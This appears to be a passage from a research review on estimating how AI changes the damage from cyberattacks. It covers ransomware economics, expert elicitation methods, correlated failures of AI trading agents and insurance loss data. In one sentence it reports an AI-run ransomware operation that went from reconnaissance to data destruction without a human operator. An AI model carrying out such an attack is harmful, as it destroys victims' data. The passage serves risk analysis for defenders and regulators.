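The human experts discussed ransom payments and recovery costs separately. Several doubted that AI would raise ransoms much, because gangs already set demands according to what a company can afford, and a company that cannot pay may shut down. Others thought AI could help gangs find more sensitive data or make worse threats, such as harming a hospital's patients.

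AI could raise recovery costs by helping attackers reach more of a company's computers. One counterargument is that small companies rarely divide their networks into separate sections, so an attacker with an administrator's password can already reach most of the computers. If so, AI would add more damage at a company with a well-divided network, where each additional section the attacker reaches adds to the cost.

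The models cannot fully represent this link because they treat each step of an attack as either succeeding or failing. An attack that encrypts 50 computers and one that encrypts 200 both count as successes, so the difference appears only if experts remember to include it in their damage estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that partial success in one step can affect recovery costs or the chance that later steps succeed.

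They also warn that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the average. In their method, experts estimate this average directly, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when doing so. If AI mainly made such disasters more likely, the experts might miss most of the change.

Some harm depends on what another criminal does later. One of the nine models covers people who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs. If 2 percent of stolen passwords lead to a ransomware attack that costs $800,000, each theft does $16,000 of harm on average. If AI helps the gangs use 4 percent of them, the average harm doubles to $32,000, even if the thieves use no AI. The researchers modelled the thefts in detail but estimated the later attacks only roughly, and they suggest joining the two models.

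### Larger victims

Murray and colleagues designed two pairs of models to test whether AI leads attackers to larger targets. One pair compares ransomware attacks on small companies, where a typical ransom is about $100,000, with attacks on large companies, where it is about $1 million. The other compares sabotage of a regional electricity company, which would cut off tens of thousands of customers, with sabotage of a company serving several states, which would cut off about a million.

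For ransomware, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Successful attacks also rose much more against small companies. For electricity companies, attackers shifted towards the larger target, especially with saturated AI, but successful attacks still grew less against it than against the smaller one. The researchers conclude that they need to model such shifts more directly.

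If the ransomware result is right, the average harm per successful attack would fall even if AI made every attack slightly more harmful. Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year on small companies, costing $0.8 million each, and 10 on large companies, costing $8 million each. If AI doubled only the successful attacks on small companies, the number of successes would rise by 91 percent but the total loss by only 50 percent. If it doubled only those on large companies, the number of successes would rise by 9 percent and the total loss by 50 percent.

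The models cannot calculate a ratio for a kind of attack that nobody attempts today, such as the researchers' example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero in the baseline, so an analyst has to estimate the number of attacks with AI directly, which is harder than judging how much an existing number would change. The researchers also chose their nine scenarios partly because those kinds of attack had been common in the past, so their results are most likely to leave out new kinds.

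### Who joins in

Whether AI brings in less skilled attackers depends on what keeps them out. Some of the human experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. LockBit, a criminal group that rents out its ransomware, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Gangs also need a reputation, because victims have to believe their threats. Other experts thought newcomers could manage without a partner by reusing old ransomware code.

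AI could also help weaker existing gangs. The experts noted that ransomware operators give the best-defended targets to their most capable partners. If AI mainly improves the less capable ones, the added attacks will tend to hit poorly defended companies, which may be smaller and have less to lose. The average damage per attack would then fall even though no individual attack became less damaging. But the weaker gangs may make so few attacks that helping them would not change the totals much.

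### How defenders respond

All nine models keep defences as they were before attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), finds that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence, but the costs may favour attackers. BIS says the effect on risk across the financial system will depend on who has the best tools, the computing power to run them and an economic reason to use them.

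Some defences, such as using AI to find and fix software flaws, mainly lower the chance of a break-in, while others, such as better backups, mainly lower the damage. An analyst who holds the damage at its old level could therefore overestimate the risk with AI if companies respond by improving their backups. But attackers also adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it, and backups do little against a threat to publish stolen files.

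### Success attracts more attempts

The four factors also affect each other. For example, more people would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often. Murray and colleagues give this example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes the method behind the nine models, but they do not model the covariance between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

Suppose an expert thinks AI will lead either to 10 gangs with a 5 percent chance of success each or to 30 gangs with a 15 percent chance each, and considers the two equally likely. Multiplying the averages, 20 gangs and 10 percent, gives 2 expected successes per round of attempts. The correct figure is the average of the two products, (0.5 + 4.5) / 2 = 2.5. If the baseline is certain, ignoring the covariance makes the risk ratio 20 percent too low.

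SaferAI's method captures some dependence. Every factor is tied to an AI capability level, so one model can raise them all together. Each run of the simulation also uses a single expert's answers throughout. If one expert thinks AI will double both the chance of success and the damage, and another thinks it will change neither, the average risk ratio is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. Mixing their answers at random would give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The method leaves out dependence between the factors within one expert's answers at a given capability level.

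Profit can make this dependence strong. In the baseline ransomware model, an attempt earns about $10,600 on average (a 6.4 percent chance of technical success times an average ransom of $165,000). If an attempt costs the gang $9,000, its profit is $1,600. If AI raises the chance of success by half, average income rises to $15,800 and profit to $6,800, more than four times as much. If the number of attempts grew in proportion to profit, the expected loss would rise more than sixfold, whereas the higher chance of success alone would raise it by half.

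Lower costs could have a similar effect without changing the chance of success or the damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes Bayesian networks for setting limits on AI, reports that the AI developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in attackers' costs. In the example, cutting the cost from $9,000 to $900 would raise the profit sixfold.

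Only part of the harm attracts attackers. The victim loses $815,000 on average, but the gang receives only the $165,000 ransom, and the rest is the cost of recovery. If AI raised ransoms, it would increase both the harm and the incentive to attack, but if it only made recovery more expensive, it would increase the harm alone.

### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

In an online exchange with SaferAI, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger noted that attacks could multiply once they become very profitable. But growing losses would also lead companies to invest in defence, and attackers would run out of easy targets. A model that multiplies separately estimated factors includes none of these effects. Roger suspected that experts who know what a particular AI system can do would make better forecasts if asked directly to estimate the total damage and explain their reasoning.

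SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to interpret them the same way. When experts disagree about a total, they may be imagining different attacks. The researchers also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s that favoured breaking questions down, but acknowledged that the results may not apply to this kind of model. A single total would not show which factor drives the risk, so it would help defenders less in choosing what to fix.

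They agreed that their factors depend on each other and said copulas could represent this dependence. They had not used copulas because each one adds parameters that experts would have to estimate, and poor estimates could do more harm than good.

Roger was unconvinced that agreement on narrow questions counts in the method's favour. If experts agree on every factor but disagree on the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the factors. The method would then hide the most important uncertainty inside a structure the organisers chose.

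That objection is strongest for feedback, which a copula alone would not fix. A copula can make high success rates and large numbers of gangs occur together, but if higher profits will bring in more gangs, the distribution for the number of gangs in the scenario with AI also has to move up. SaferAI's experts may have allowed for this, because SaferAI asked them how many gangs there would be with AI. But an expert answering that question may not have had in mind the success rate they gave elsewhere.

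Asking experts for the total also does not ensure that they account for how attackers and defenders would respond, because they would have to work this out mentally. The Swedish researchers who rated 105 incidents mostly did not even multiply probability by severity. The argument for asking about the total is that the question leaves nothing out by design, but we don't yet know how well experts would take everything into account. SaferAI's researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the detailed model.

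*Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how much AI could increase the damage from worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine without human help. It uses both a model of attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage they cause, and a 2025 survey that asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about total damage. It concludes that worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits.

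In the survey, respondents' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if that capability became widely available. Their median estimate of expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Holding the harm fixed and using the first figure would give a risk ratio of about 3, near the middle of that range. But this agreement is only weak support for the detailed model, because respondents could draw on an interim version of the report when they answered.

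### Errors at the worst time

AI can also change the harm when nobody is attacking. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the fraction of the debt lost if the borrower defaults, and the amount owed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this formula to AI agents, which take actions such as making trades instead of only giving predictions. The three terms become the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads.

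They also borrow the idea of wrong-way risk from banking, where it means that a bank has more at stake with a borrower or trading partner just when that party is more likely to default. An AI agent could create a similar risk if it made more mistakes in a crisis, when each mistake does more harm.

Suppose one trading day in ten is a crisis. A mistake costs $1 million on a calm day and $10 million in a crisis.

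| | Chance of a mistake, calm day | Chance of a mistake, crisis | Average chance | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trader | 2% | 2% | 2% | $38,000 |
| AI agent | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | $59,000 |

The agent makes 30 percent fewer mistakes than the human, but its expected loss is 55 percent higher. A mistake on any given day costs the same for both, but the average cost per mistake rises from $1.9 million to $4.2 million because a larger share of the agent's mistakes happen in a crisis. An analyst who held the average cost fixed would conclude that replacing the human had reduced the risk by 30 percent.

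Nagaraj and Lee focus mainly on many agents that share one AI model. Suppose 1,000 banks each use an agent with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the agents fail independently, some will almost certainly fail that year, and the average number of failures is 10. If one flaw makes them all fail together, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99 percent chance that none do, so the average is still 10. The expected loss is also the same if each failure does a fixed amount of harm. But it is higher with a shared model if each bank's failure does more harm when the others fail too, for example because no healthy bank is left to take over payments.

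A shared model can also make an attack more likely. In their analysis, the gain from an attack can grow with the number of institutions using the model, while the cost of finding a flaw stays the same. If a flaw costs $1 million to find and earns the attacker $100,000 per bank, the attacker would lose money if five banks used the model but profit if 50 did. Wider use of the model can therefore raise both the probability of an attack and its harm.

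These results are mathematical, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk and that regulators would have to limit how much institutions depend on any one model. That conclusion rests partly on the assumption that some harmful actions are irreversible and that no review can stop them in time.

### What loss records show so far

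Insurance and incident records could show whether AI-assisted attacks do more damage than others, but so far they give only indirect evidence. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) cites industry data in which cyber losses, particularly large ones, have become more frequent and more severe. The data combine attacks made with and without AI, so they cannot show how much AI contributed to either trend.

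The cyber insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* that none of its claims in the first half of 2026 came from the period's most prominent AI attacks. One of these was a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER, which ran from reconnaissance to the destruction of data without a human operator. Resilience instead sees AI making older methods, especially phishing, much more effective. This fits a model in which AI mainly raises an attack's chance of success, but the evidence covers only one insurer's customers over six months, and a more effective phishing email might also lead to a larger theft.

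Comparing average damage directly would require knowing what each attack cost and whether the attacker used AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give exact costs, although insurers probably hold such figures privately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies and how many led to data breaches, and found no public source with complete figures for any year.

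Even complete records could mislead if the attackers who use AI differ from those who don't. Suppose that AI makes any attack 20 percent more damaging, and that all novices use it but no experts do. The novices' average damage rises from $50,000 to $60,000, while the experts' stays at $500,000. In the records, AI-assisted attacks would appear about an eighth as damaging as the others, even though AI made each of them more damaging.
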